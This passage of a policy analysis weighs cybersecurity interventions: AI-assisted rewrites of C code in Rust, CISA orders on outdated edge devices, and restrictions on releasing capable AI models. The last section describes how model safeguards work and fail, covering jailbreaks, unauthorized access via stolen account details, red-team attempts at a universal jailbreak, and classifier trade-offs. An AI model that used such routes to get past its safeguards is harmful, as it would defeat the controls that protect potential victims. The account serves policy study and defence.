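|---|---|
| None | $2 billion |
| Repairs cost nothing | $1.8 billion |
| Attackers exploit 0.1% of flaws | $580 million |
| 30% of users adopt the new code, and the old code still needs repairs | $530 million |
| As in the previous row, and half of the blocked harm returns by other routes | $270 million |
| The code has one flaw per 10,000 lines | $200 million |
| The last two rows combined | $27 million |

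Some inputs look reasonable. The 0.5% rate is close to the share of flaws VulnCheck traced to Anthropic that were exploited, though that share rests on only two cases. The weakest assumption is that each exploited flaw causes one average loss, because one flaw in a shared library can harm thousands of organizations. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate of at least $500 million for Heartbleed, a 2014 memory error in OpenSSL that let outsiders read secret data from at least half a million servers. One such event among the 370 would add a quarter to their total.

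The largest omission, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. The calculation treats every user as protected once the new code exists, although Bradley and Sastry acknowledge elsewhere that organizations may be slow to deploy it and that attackers will move to other methods. Their $2 billion estimate is better read as the gain if everyone switched and no attacker adapted.

### New code first

The strongest evidence that Rust prevents memory errors comes from Google's Android operating system. In November 2025, the Android team reported that it had found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust and caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code.

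The comparison favors Rust somewhat, because the C and C++ code is older, so people have had more time to find its flaws. One flaw is also too few to measure a rate precisely. But even if the true rate in Rust were 50 times the measured rate, it would be only a hundredth of the rate in C and C++.

Google achieved much of Android's improvement without rewriting old code. Memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years, according to a figure Bradley and Sastry cite, while Google concentrated on writing new code in safer languages. This works because developers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, while new C code keeps adding more. In 2024, Google estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

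Suppose a program contains 800 memory errors, and its developers find half of the remaining ones every two years (invented figures). If they write all new code in Rust, 100 errors will be left after six years, even if they rewrite none of the old code. This adds little cost, since they had to write the new code in some language anyway.

For The Great Refactor, this means Android's historical rate is a poor guide to how many flaws are left in old libraries. One memory error per 1,000 lines would be a high estimate for code that people have been repairing for 20 years. It also means funders should look beyond age and choose libraries that handle files or messages from strangers and have too few maintainers to keep up with reports. AI makes these libraries more urgent to replace, because it can find old flaws faster than one or two volunteers can fix them.

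### How Google rewrote giflib

Giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images, has only about 3,000 lines, but it processes untrusted files, so a malicious image might exploit any memory error in it. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the library's AI-assisted replacement as a way to reduce that danger. 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, describes how two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, replaced the library.

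The engineers first gave the C code to Google's Gemini model and asked for a Rust version. The new library had to keep the same function names and data layouts so that existing C programs could use it without changes. Gemini produced a draft quickly, but the engineers had to correct how it handled the ownership and lifetime of memory, particularly where Rust and C code exchanged data. C lets two parts of a program share memory without stating which must release it, so a translator has to work out what the original programmer intended.

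They then compared how the two versions decoded more than 30 million real GIF files, a method called differential testing. Gemini helped repair the Rust code until the images matched bit for bit. If the final version matched on all 30 million files, the rate of visible differences on similar files is almost certainly below one in 10 million.

Attackers do not send ordinary files, however, so the engineers also used differential fuzzing. A fuzzer automatically changes parts of an input file and feeds the altered file to both versions. When their outputs differ, it saves the file for someone to investigate. The fuzzer ran for six days and made 200 million attempts, or nearly 400 a second. The old program supplies the expected output, so the method does not require a written definition of correct behavior. It cannot reveal a mistake that produces the same output in both versions.

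A difference can also mean that the old program was wrong. The fuzzer exposed two faults in the C version. The code for decompressing image data mishandled an unusual case, and an earlier patch to giflib had introduced a flaw that let the library write outside its buffer. Outside researchers later reported the second flaw, which was catalogued as CVE-2026-26740. Google had already moved its production systems to the Rust version by then, so the flaw did not affect them.

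This is good evidence that a rewrite can protect its users from a flaw before the public learns about it. But it comes from one small library, and Google controlled the servers that used it. The new version ran about as fast as the old one, and Google reduced delays by no longer running image decoding in sandboxes (isolated compartments that limit the damage from a break-in). That recovered some of the project's cost but also removed a second barrier, so any mistake left in the code that connects Rust to C could now do more damage. Google published the new library as giflib-rs for others to use.

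The published accounts do not report how many hours the engineers worked. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight. If two engineers each spent one to three months on the project at $200,000 a year, their time cost $33,000 to $100,000, or $11 to $33 per line of C. The Great Refactor's entire budget is about $1 per line.

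### What larger migrations cost

Bigger rewrites can be much cheaper per line because the same tests and tools serve more code. GitHub moved the Copilot runtime, the software that runs its AI coding assistant's sessions and tools, from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) quotes Toub's estimate that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

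GitHub used AI to port its Copilot runtime to Rust in 14.5 weeks. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, puts the cost of model use at roughly $120,000 for more than 800,000 lines of Rust, or about 15 cents a line. Toub led the port, and assuming a salary of $200,000 a year, 14.5 weeks of one engineer's time adds about $56,000. This brings the cost to 22 cents a line, excluding the time of colleagues who reviewed the work and built parts of it. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the changes were made in 128 separate batches, which let GitHub keep releasing new versions during the port.

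Anthropic gives a similar range for million-line migrations. It says they used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years and now cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Bun's move to Rust used about $165,000 of model time at list prices.

At 15 cents a line, translating 100 million lines would cost $15 million in model use, three times what The Great Refactor set aside for it. Falling prices could easily close that gap, but the number of separate projects is a harder problem. If the average library has 20,000 lines, the target covers 5,000 libraries, and the full budget allows less than $20,000 for each. Each library also needs its own tests, a maintainer's agreement and users willing to switch, and cheaper translation doesn't reduce those costs.

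GitHub's figures also don't measure how much a rewrite improves security. TypeScript already prevents most memory errors, and so does Python, which Anthropic replaced with Rust in its Messages API to use less computing power.

#### Why checking can cost more than writing

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps send requests to Claude models mainly through the Messages API. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the central code in about a week. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), getting that code ready for customers took months. If that preparation took three months, writing the first version took about 7% of the total time.

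A model can translate old code in days because it can work on many files at once and run the tests after every change. But tests cover only what their writers thought of, and users of a live system come to depend on undocumented behavior, such as the exact wording of an error message. An image library may accept slightly damaged files that it should reject under its specification, and a hospital's scanner may have been producing such files for ten years. A Rust version that follows the specification would reject those files and break the hospital's system.

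Anthropic therefore used the old API to check the new one, much as Google did with giflib, and teams of Claude agents tracked down the differences. AI can do much of this work too, but someone still has to decide which differences matter, and some appear only when real customers send requests. An operator that handles millions of requests a day will find those differences sooner than a volunteer whose library runs on other people's computers.

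Researchers are trying to automate more of the checking. *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (Rudra, 2026) describes a three-year project at the University of Bristol, supported by Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. Language models will translate the code, and the system will then use fuzzing and mathematical checks to show that the new version behaves like the old one. Rudra calls this second step the harder half. The test cases are two security components of Ubuntu, though Canonical does not plan to put the results into either soon. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) describes a $5 million award to a group of four universities under a related program at DARPA, the US defense research agency.

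Daniel Stenberg's data-transfer tool, curl, illustrates the gap between writing and maintaining code. At least two people or groups published AI-assisted Rust versions of curl in 2026, and one claimed to have spent just $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) replies that writing code once was never the difficult part. AI models had trained on curl's code for years and could draw on excellent documentation and thousands of test cases. Stenberg credits curl's quality to many years of decisions and user feedback, and somebody would have to put the same work into a replacement.

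Stenberg is obviously attached to the original, but the point about tests is a problem for The Great Refactor. Bradley and Sastry want to translate libraries that have few resources but enough tests to check the translation. A library maintained by one overworked volunteer often lacks those tests, and writing them requires someone who knows what the code is supposed to do.

### New bugs and partial rewrites

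A rewrite can introduce flaws that the old program did not have. Rust prevents Margaret1 from overwriting the administrator byte, but it does not stop a programmer from forgetting to ask for a password. A model might also copy such a mistake from the C version. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,653 C programs and found that some types of vulnerability survived translation. The best performer, GPT-4o, reached an 80% success rate after repeated repairs, but it is now very old, so that figure is weak evidence about current models. The security result is more likely to still hold, because a translator that preserves a program's behavior will normally preserve its logical mistakes too.

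Rust programs can also have memory errors. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that a Microsoft lab used an AI scanner to find several in the library that nearly all Rust programs use. They came from unsafe code beneath functions that looked safe, including code that wrongly relied on the operating system or a programmer's own additions. Anthropic found a problem in the compiler itself that could let a five-line program with no unsafe code read memory after releasing it (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*).

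These findings weaken the claim that safe Rust never has memory errors, but they barely change the case for using it. The compiler bug requires unusual source code, and an attacker who sends a file to a hospital can't change the source code of the hospital's software. A fix to the compiler or the standard library also reaches every Rust program that developers later rebuild with it, while C developers have to find the mistakes in each project separately.

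A bigger limitation is that partial rewrites leave unsafe code in the program. If a Rust image decoder runs in the same program as nine C libraries, a memory error in any of the nine can still overwrite the decoder's data. Rewriting one of ten equally flawed libraries removes at most a tenth of the program's memory errors, and an attacker can still look for errors in the other nine. The gain is larger if the rewrite starts with the code that outsiders can reach most easily.

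Developers often choose where to start for reasons other than security. The web browser Ladybird began its move to Rust with parts of its JavaScript engine because, according to its lead developer, they were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests (quoted in Willison 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*). The choice also made sense for security, since a browser's JavaScript engine runs code from untrusted websites.

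### Devices and slow adoption

Many memory errors are in devices that will never receive the new code. Bradley and Sastry give the example of dnsmasq, a small networking program that has one primary maintainer and runs on home routers, Android and many internet-connected devices. Errors disclosed in 2017 let attackers run commands on affected devices. A Rust version would protect a router only if its manufacturer built new firmware (the device's built-in software) and the owner installed it. Some devices also have processors that Rust supports poorly, or too little storage for a larger program.

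On ordinary computers, adoption depends heavily on a few distributors. Prossimo, a nonprofit project that develops memory-safe replacements for important software, succeeded with sudo, the command that gives Linux users administrator powers. Its Rust version became the default in Ubuntu in late 2025, so millions of users got it without having to choose it. Prossimo's *Four Years of Momentum* also shows that progress has been uneven, since the project was still looking for organizations to adopt Rustls, its existing library for encrypted connections.

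A maintainer who does not know Rust has good reason to refuse a translation, because every later bug report would concern code they cannot easily review. But if they refuse, the Rust version becomes a separate project that needs its own maintainer. The Great Refactor's $10 million in grants and five adoption specialists are meant to help, but spread across 5,000 libraries, the grants come to $2,000 per library. Funding only the 200 most important libraries would provide $50,000 each, which could pay for several months of a maintainer's time.

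Governments have so far relied mostly on persuasion. The security vendor Curtail notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA asked software makers, in nonbinding guidance, to publish plans for memory safety by January 1, 2026. Bradley and Sastry suggest that federal purchasing rules should favor memory-safe products. Such rules could give suppliers a reason to switch at little direct cost to the government, though suppliers would probably pass some of their costs on to customers.

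### The five estimates

These estimates are for a program with The Great Refactor's budget that concentrates on the most exposed libraries.

| Factor | Central estimate | Plausible range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $200 million | $100 million to $600 million | Assumed, apart from the proposed budget |
| Delay (D) | 4 years | 2 to 8 years | Inferred from Prossimo's experience and the proposal's timetable |
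| Share addressed (s) | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4% | Assumed |
| Reduction achieved (r) | 15% | 3% to 40% | Assumed |
| Substitution (σ) | 50% | 30% to 80% | Assumed |

The cost is the $98 million budget plus about $100 million for adoption, which would let 500 organizations each assign one engineer for a year at $200,000.

The estimate of the share of losses addressed starts from the 3% assigned to the 100 projects in the open-source fund and assumes that half of those losses involve memory errors. The familiar figure of 70% would be too high because it is the share of flaws in C and C++ code that are memory errors, not a share of losses, and much important open-source software uses other languages.

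The reduction assumes that the program completes half of the rewrites it plans, that 30% of at-risk users adopt them, and that the new code has almost no memory errors. Adoption is the least certain of these. It could be far higher if Ubuntu and a few large cloud companies made the rewrites their default, but unofficial Rust versions that nobody maintained might reach almost no one. Substitution is the same as for early access and the open-source fund.

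With baseline harm of $100 billion a year, the program would avert about $113 million a year once the new code was in use. Because of the delay, the first five years after the decision would include only one year of benefit, worth a little more than half the program's cost. Over ten years, the program would avert $675 million, more than three times its cost. With baseline harm of $500 billion a year, it would avert about $3.4 billion over ten years.

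The ten-year figure attributes six years of protection to the program, which is generous because AI is making rewrites cheaper and someone else might do the same work later. If others would have replaced the same libraries two years afterward, only those two years of protection would count, worth $225 million at the lower baseline, barely more than the program cost.

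## Orders to remove exposed and outdated devices

Once a router's manufacturer stops issuing updates, patches and rewrites can't help, and the owner can only replace the router, disconnect it or put another barrier in front of it. Owners tend to put this off because it costs money and the old router still seems to work, but a government order gives them a deadline.

### Why attackers start at the edge

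Edge devices connect an organization's network to the internet. They include routers, firewalls and VPN gateways, which let staff log in from home. They have to accept traffic from strangers, so an attacker can reach them without first tricking an employee. They also often have privileged access to the network behind them, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, so one break-in can lead to many others.

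Attackers can find these devices at almost no cost. Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that modern tools can scan every address in IPv4, the internet's older numbering system, in a few minutes. A device's reply often reveals its model and software version. To illustrate with invented figures, if an exploit for one firewall model costs $50,000 to develop and works on 1,000 of the devices a scan finds, the attacker has spent $50 per victim.

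Many devices also have a management interface, a page where an administrator logs in to change the settings. Few people need it, and they seldom need to reach it from the open internet. If outsiders can reach it, they can try stolen passwords or exploit a flaw in the page.

Devices become riskier when support ends. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's NCSC, defines an end-of-support device as one whose maker no longer monitors it for defects or supplies patches. A flaw found after support ends stays open for as long as the device is in use. Giving defenders early access to a better model cannot change that, because nobody is left to write a patch. Attackers can still use the same models to search the abandoned software for flaws.

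### CISA's directives

A binding operational directive is a compulsory instruction from CISA to US federal civilian agencies. Four of them deal with exposed or outdated equipment:

| Directive | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploited vulnerabilities (BOD 22-01, 2021) | Fix every flaw on CISA's list or remove the device | Usually two weeks, or six months for flaws catalogued before 2021 |
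| Exposed management interfaces (BOD 23-02, 2023) | Take the login page off the public internet or put a separate access check in front of it | 14 days after discovery or a warning from CISA |
| Unsupported edge devices (BOD 26-02, February 2026) | List these devices and replace them | 3 months for the list, 12 months to remove devices already out of support, 18 months for all those identified |
| Risk-based patching (BOD 26-04, June 2026, replacing BOD 22-01) | Fix the most dangerous flaws first and, for the worst, check for a break-in | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade |

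CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. These are fewer than 4% of all known flaws, so agencies can use the list to focus on the few that matter. CISA grants no waivers, so if an agency cannot patch a device in time, or the device no longer gets patches, the agency must remove it from its network or isolate it. CISA has also ordered removals in emergencies. In 2025, *ED 25-03* required agencies to account for all their Cisco ASA and Firepower firewalls and disconnect the unsupported ones.

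Some attacks will happen before a two-week deadline even if everyone meets it. According to CISA, attackers began using 42% of the exploited flaws on the day the flaws became public, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. At least half have therefore already been exploited when the deadline expires. The deadline can still prevent a lot of harm, because the first attacks on a flaw rarely reach every vulnerable device.

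CISA (2026) replaced BOD 22-01 in June, citing the risk that AI will speed up attacks. Each patching deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the device, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total control. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies have three days to fix a listed flaw in a publicly exposed device if attackers can automate the attack or take total control. If outsiders cannot reach the device, the three-day limit applies only if attackers can do both. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline, so agencies have a reason to reduce exposure even before a patch is ready.

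For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also look for signs of a break-in. A patch rarely removes an intruder who is already inside (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies have until about December 7, 2026, to meet the new timelines in every case.

PHP2Shell was an early test of short deadlines. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on October 27 that agencies had until October 29 to address the flaws. That was eight days after PHP released its patch and 12 days after the first known exploit attempts, so an agency could have met the deadline and still been exposed for more than a week.

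### How much faster agencies fix flaws

The best available measurement comes from Bitsight, a company that scans the internet and sells security ratings. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) covered more than a million organizations and found that 35% had at least one listed flaw visible from the internet during 2023. Organizations took a median of 175 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix other flaws.

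That gap is weak evidence about the directive's effect. CISA lists flaws that attackers are using and that have a clear remedy, so owners would probably have fixed many of them sooner anyway. The Record reported the result as a benefit of the list both inside and outside government, but most of the organizations in the study were not required to follow it.

Comparing federal agencies with other organizations is more useful, because it covers the same list and the same deadlines. On average, organizations fixed 40% of listed flaws on time, and federal agencies were 63% more likely to do so, which implies a rate of about 65%. Agencies therefore left about 35% of flaws open at the deadline, compared with 60% for organizations on average, a reduction of about 42%.

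Some of that difference may have existed before the directive. Federal agencies have security staff, and CISA scans their networks, so they might have been faster than the average company without any order. But many companies follow CISA's list voluntarily, which would make the directive's effect look smaller than it was. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the listed flaws, though these were visible from the internet, the kind that matters most here.

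Voluntary use of the list has not kept up with the threat. Organizations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as quoted by Tenable. The median patching time rose from 32 to 43 days, according to the same report, as cited by Heaton (2026) in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*.

The order on unsupported devices is too new to judge. Agencies do not have to remove the first group until February 2027.

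### What insurance claims can show

Unlike most researchers, insurers can link a company's visible equipment to its later losses. Coalition, a US cyber insurer, reported that customers with internet-exposed Cisco ASA firewalls were nearly five times as likely as others to make a claim in 2023. Customers with exposed Fortinet devices were about twice as likely as others to make one.

To turn such a ratio into a share of claims, an analyst also needs to know how common the devices are. Suppose 10 of every 100 customers (an invented figure) have a firewall that makes a claim five times as likely. If each of the other 90 has one unit of risk, the total is 90 + 50 = 140 units. Without the firewalls, the total would be 100, so the firewalls account for 40 of the 140 units, or 29%. With a ratio of two, they would account for only 9%.

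Those shares assume that the firewall causes all the extra risk, which is unlikely. A company that leaves an old firewall exposed may also reuse passwords, skip backups and ignore warnings. Or it may be larger, with more devices and more money to steal. If such differences explain half of the extra risk in the example, the firewalls' share falls from 29% to 14%. In a better test, an insurer would warn a randomly chosen half of a group of similar customers about their devices, and researchers would then follow the whole group.

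Insurers also have an interest in the answer, because they pay fewer claims if customers remove risky equipment, and some sell monitoring services that find it. They have a reason to measure risk carefully, since they lose money if they misjudge it, but they choose which results to publish.

A modern firewall does not stop an attacker who has a valid password. Coalition traced 58% of its 2024 ransomware claims to perimeter devices such as VPN gateways and firewalls, but attackers got in more often with stolen credentials than through software flaws. Heaton reports Verizon's finding that about 31% of all breaches began with an exploited flaw. Patching and replacing devices could therefore address at most roughly that share of breaches, and a smaller share of losses, because fraud also causes losses.

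### Who pays for the replacement

Replacing an old device early costs its owner less than the full price of a new one. Suppose a firewall costs $7,000 with installation and lasts seven years, and an order makes its owner replace it two years sooner than planned. The owner would have bought a new one eventually, so the order costs about two years' use of a firewall, or $2,000. The owner still has to pay the full $7,000 now, which can be a serious problem for a town water department.

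Buying replacements may not be the largest expense, because someone also has to find every device, check what depends on it and schedule downtime. If a utility's only technician uses an old VPN gateway to control pumps at night, disconnecting it before a replacement is ready could force the technician to drive to each pumping station. The technician might instead improvise a connection that is less secure than the gateway.

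The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts more of the burden on manufacturers by requiring them to supply security updates for a product's expected life, normally at least five years. The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment put total compliance costs at up to about €29 billion, or roughly 2% of the market's sales of about €1,485 billion. Manufacturers will probably pass much of that cost on to customers.

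The Commission estimated that the law could save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year in losses from incidents. That is more than the $100 billion used here as a low baseline for all yearly cyber losses, so the estimate depends on total losses being much higher. The law also covers nearly every product with software in it, from toys to industrial controllers, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of replacing old routers. But its update requirement should mean that fewer new routers stop getting updates while people still use them.

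### Trailing-edge organizations

Murphy and Stone argue that the debate over whether AI favors attack or defense leaves out most companies. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

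This neglect may have been a sensible gamble while skilled attackers were scarce and the police caught some of them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change that by running attacks with little supervision, helping unskilled people attack and removing clues to who was responsible. Suppose an attack on a small clinic costs $5,000 in skilled labor and brings in $2,000 on average (invented figures), so no profit-seeking criminal would attempt it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the clinic becomes a target even though its security hasn't changed.

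Better defensive tools may not reach such organizations in time. Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, a US credit reporting agency. In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building websites, announced a critical flaw. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax, whose staff circulated the warning and patched within days but missed one old web application. Attackers broke in through it on May 13, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. The attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans.

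Equifax already had a patch, a warning and a security team, so a model that finds new flaws would not have helped. A patching deadline might not have helped either, because the staff believed they had finished patching. The company's main problem was not knowing what systems it owned. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automated patching, but Equifax had not acted on it. Both of CISA's 2026 directives require agencies to identify exposed equipment, which addresses this weakness more directly than another deadline would.

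Murphy and Stone acknowledge that AI could also help with inventories, for example by spotting forgotten servers in network traffic. But every company's network is different, so someone has to fit the tool to it and keep it running. They argue mostly from incentives, supported by surveys and a few famous cases, including Equifax, which was much larger than the typical neglected business. Their argument is persuasive about the obstacles to adoption but doesn't show how many organizations would respond to cheaper tools.

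CISA's orders do not apply to most of these organizations. A CISA official told AFCEA, an association for defense and security technology, that the agency's authority extends only to the federal civilian executive branch. CISA encourages states and infrastructure operators to follow the directives but cannot require them to.

Contracts put pressure on some organizations that the orders do not bind. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by December 7. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, suggests that insurers may treat the three-day limit as a benchmark, although it does not bind them. A small hospital with no federal technology contract and no cyber insurance would face neither pressure, so legislators or a health regulator would have to impose requirements on it directly.

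Murphy and Stone would instead let people sue a company that loses their data after failing to follow reasonable security practices, with minimum standards set by law. They concede that this might not change what small companies do, since those companies may not know the standards or have a lawyer to explain them. An order to replace a named device model by a certain date is much easier to understand.

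### Enforcement and small budgets

Agencies do not always comply with compulsory orders. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) describes an inspector general's review of a different directive, which set security requirements for cloud services. By the June 2025 deadline, 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted every mandatory policy, and 78 still had not in February 2026. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives, and SecurityWeek notes that the 2021 order on exploited flaws carried no penalty for missed deadlines either.

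The inspector general's count is harsh because it treats an agency that adopted all but one policy as a failure. It is consistent with Bitsight's finding that agencies fix flaws faster than other organizations, since agencies can miss a strict standard and still be safer than they would have been without it. But the review gives little reason to expect that a similar order without penalties would do better among thousands of hospitals and utilities.

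Organizations may also do the paperwork without reducing the risk. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked Mascellino who would make sure that agencies assess their risks, given deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff. This is a stronger objection to the risk-based patching rules than to orders about devices, because an outside scan can often confirm that a login page is no longer on the internet, while judging a risk assessment takes an expert. But scans cannot find everything, and an agency that leaves a device off its inventory may appear to have complied.

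Penalties could make things worse for small operators. A fine would take money from a water utility that cannot afford a firewall, and subsidies for AI tools would not cover one. Murphy and Stone suggest that governments provide or subsidize security audits for organizations without their own experts. A government could combine these audits with grants for replacement devices and reserve fines for organizations that can pay. Grants would not lower the total cost, but they would make compliance more likely.

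### The five estimates

These estimates are for an order covering 20,000 hospitals, utilities, local governments and similar organizations. Each must replace its unsupported edge devices within a year and take management pages off the public internet.

| Factor | Central estimate | Plausible range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $300 million | $100 million to $1 billion | Assumed |
| Delay (D) | 12 months | 1 to 24 months | Inferred from CISA's deadlines |
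| Share addressed (s) | 1% | 0.3% to 3% | Assumed |
| Reduction achieved (r) | 25% | 5% to 40% | Inferred from the comparison of federal agencies with others |
| Substitution (σ) | 60% | 30% to 90% | Assumed |

If each organization replaces four devices two years early, at $2,000 each, and spends 40 hours at $100 an hour on its inventory, the cost is $12,000 per organization, or $240 million across all organizations. Enforcement and technical help add $60 million. First-year bills would be higher, at about $700 million, because owners have to pay the full price of the new devices.

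The estimate for early access attributes 10% of losses to software flaws. This estimate starts from that share and assumes that 40% of those losses pass through edge devices and that the covered organizations suffer a quarter of the edge-device losses. With baseline losses of $100 billion a year, each organization loses an average of $50,000 a year, or one attack of average cost ($815,000) about every 16 years. That average is probably too high for a small water utility and too low for a large hospital.

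The reduction is lower than the 42% implied by Bitsight's data because some attackers will get in before the deadline, others will use stolen passwords, and the new devices will have flaws of their own. Substitution is higher than for the other interventions because the order protects only the owners it covers, while a patch protects everyone who installs it. An attacker with an exploit for an old firewall can use it unchanged on another organization that still has one.

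If baseline harm is $100 billion a year, the order would avert $100 million of it a year. The benefit lasts two years, because the owners would have replaced the devices by then anyway, so the total is $200 million, or two-thirds of the cost. If baseline harm is $500 billion a year, the total is $1 billion, more than three times the cost.

The order's login-page requirement is probably more cost-effective. Blocking outside access to a page might take a technician four hours, which would cost $400 at the same hourly rate, or $8 million for all 20,000 organizations. If this step alone produced a tenth of the order's benefit, it would avert $20 million in losses at the lower baseline, 2.5 times its cost.

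## Restricting the release of capable models

A release restriction is meant to keep a capable AI model away from people who would misuse it. It gives defenders time to fix weaknesses but doesn't fix any itself, unlike replacing an old firewall, which helps against attackers whatever tools they have. Its value depends on how soon attackers find an equivalent model and on what defenders fix before then.

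### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | How it works | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The public cannot use the model at all | Claude Mythos Preview, from April 7 |
| Safeguards | Anyone can use the model, but a filter blocks or diverts cyber requests | Claude Fable 5, from June 9 |
| Vetting | People who show a legitimate need get a version with fewer safeguards | Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak Red |
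| Government limits | Officials decide who may have access | The US order of June 12 |

Each of these measures can fail. Someone can steal a withheld model or reach it through someone else's account. A user can find wording that gets a request past a safeguard (a jailbreak). A criminal can pass vetting by posing as a security company. A government can choose the wrong criterion for access. For example, a rule that limits access to Americans admits an American criminal and excludes the security team of a Canadian hospital.

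The unauthorized users who reached Mythos Preview on its first day reportedly belonged to a private Discord group and relied on details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. They used the model through an online service, where Anthropic could cut them off. Theft of the model's parameters would have been far worse, because nobody could have taken the copy back.

Withholding a model also achieves less once a competitor has a similar one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. OpenAI had added its own safeguards, so attackers did not get an unrestricted substitute, but delaying their access then depended on two companies' controls instead of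 one's.

### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When they detect a cyber request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards, which also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, the safeguards reduce Fable 5 to roughly Opus 4.8's level on cyber tasks. Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits.

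Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, although AISI made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find one eventually. It hopes to make the search slow and expensive enough that its monitoring catches the attacker first, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to support that monitoring.

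Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. Suppose, using invented figures, that users send a million cyber requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones stops 900 harmful requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. If Anthropic tuned it to catch 99%, it might wrongly block 10% of the legitimate requests, or about 100,000. The stricter setting would then stop 90 more harmful requests and about 80,000 more legitimate ones.

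Anthropic accepted many such mistakes with Fable 5 to release the model sooner. It has since become somewhat less strict. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 also passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does.

### The order of June 12

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

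The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, attackers could still use other models to do everything described in the Amazon report after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern that would support a different one.

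A second concern, unauthorized access to restricted models, may have been more serious because an outsider using Mythos 5 would have had abilities that weaker models lack. Matthew Ferren, who previously worked on military cyber strategy at the Department of Defense, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that such access also reportedly prompted the order. But a ban based on nationality addresses poor account security only indirectly.

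On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

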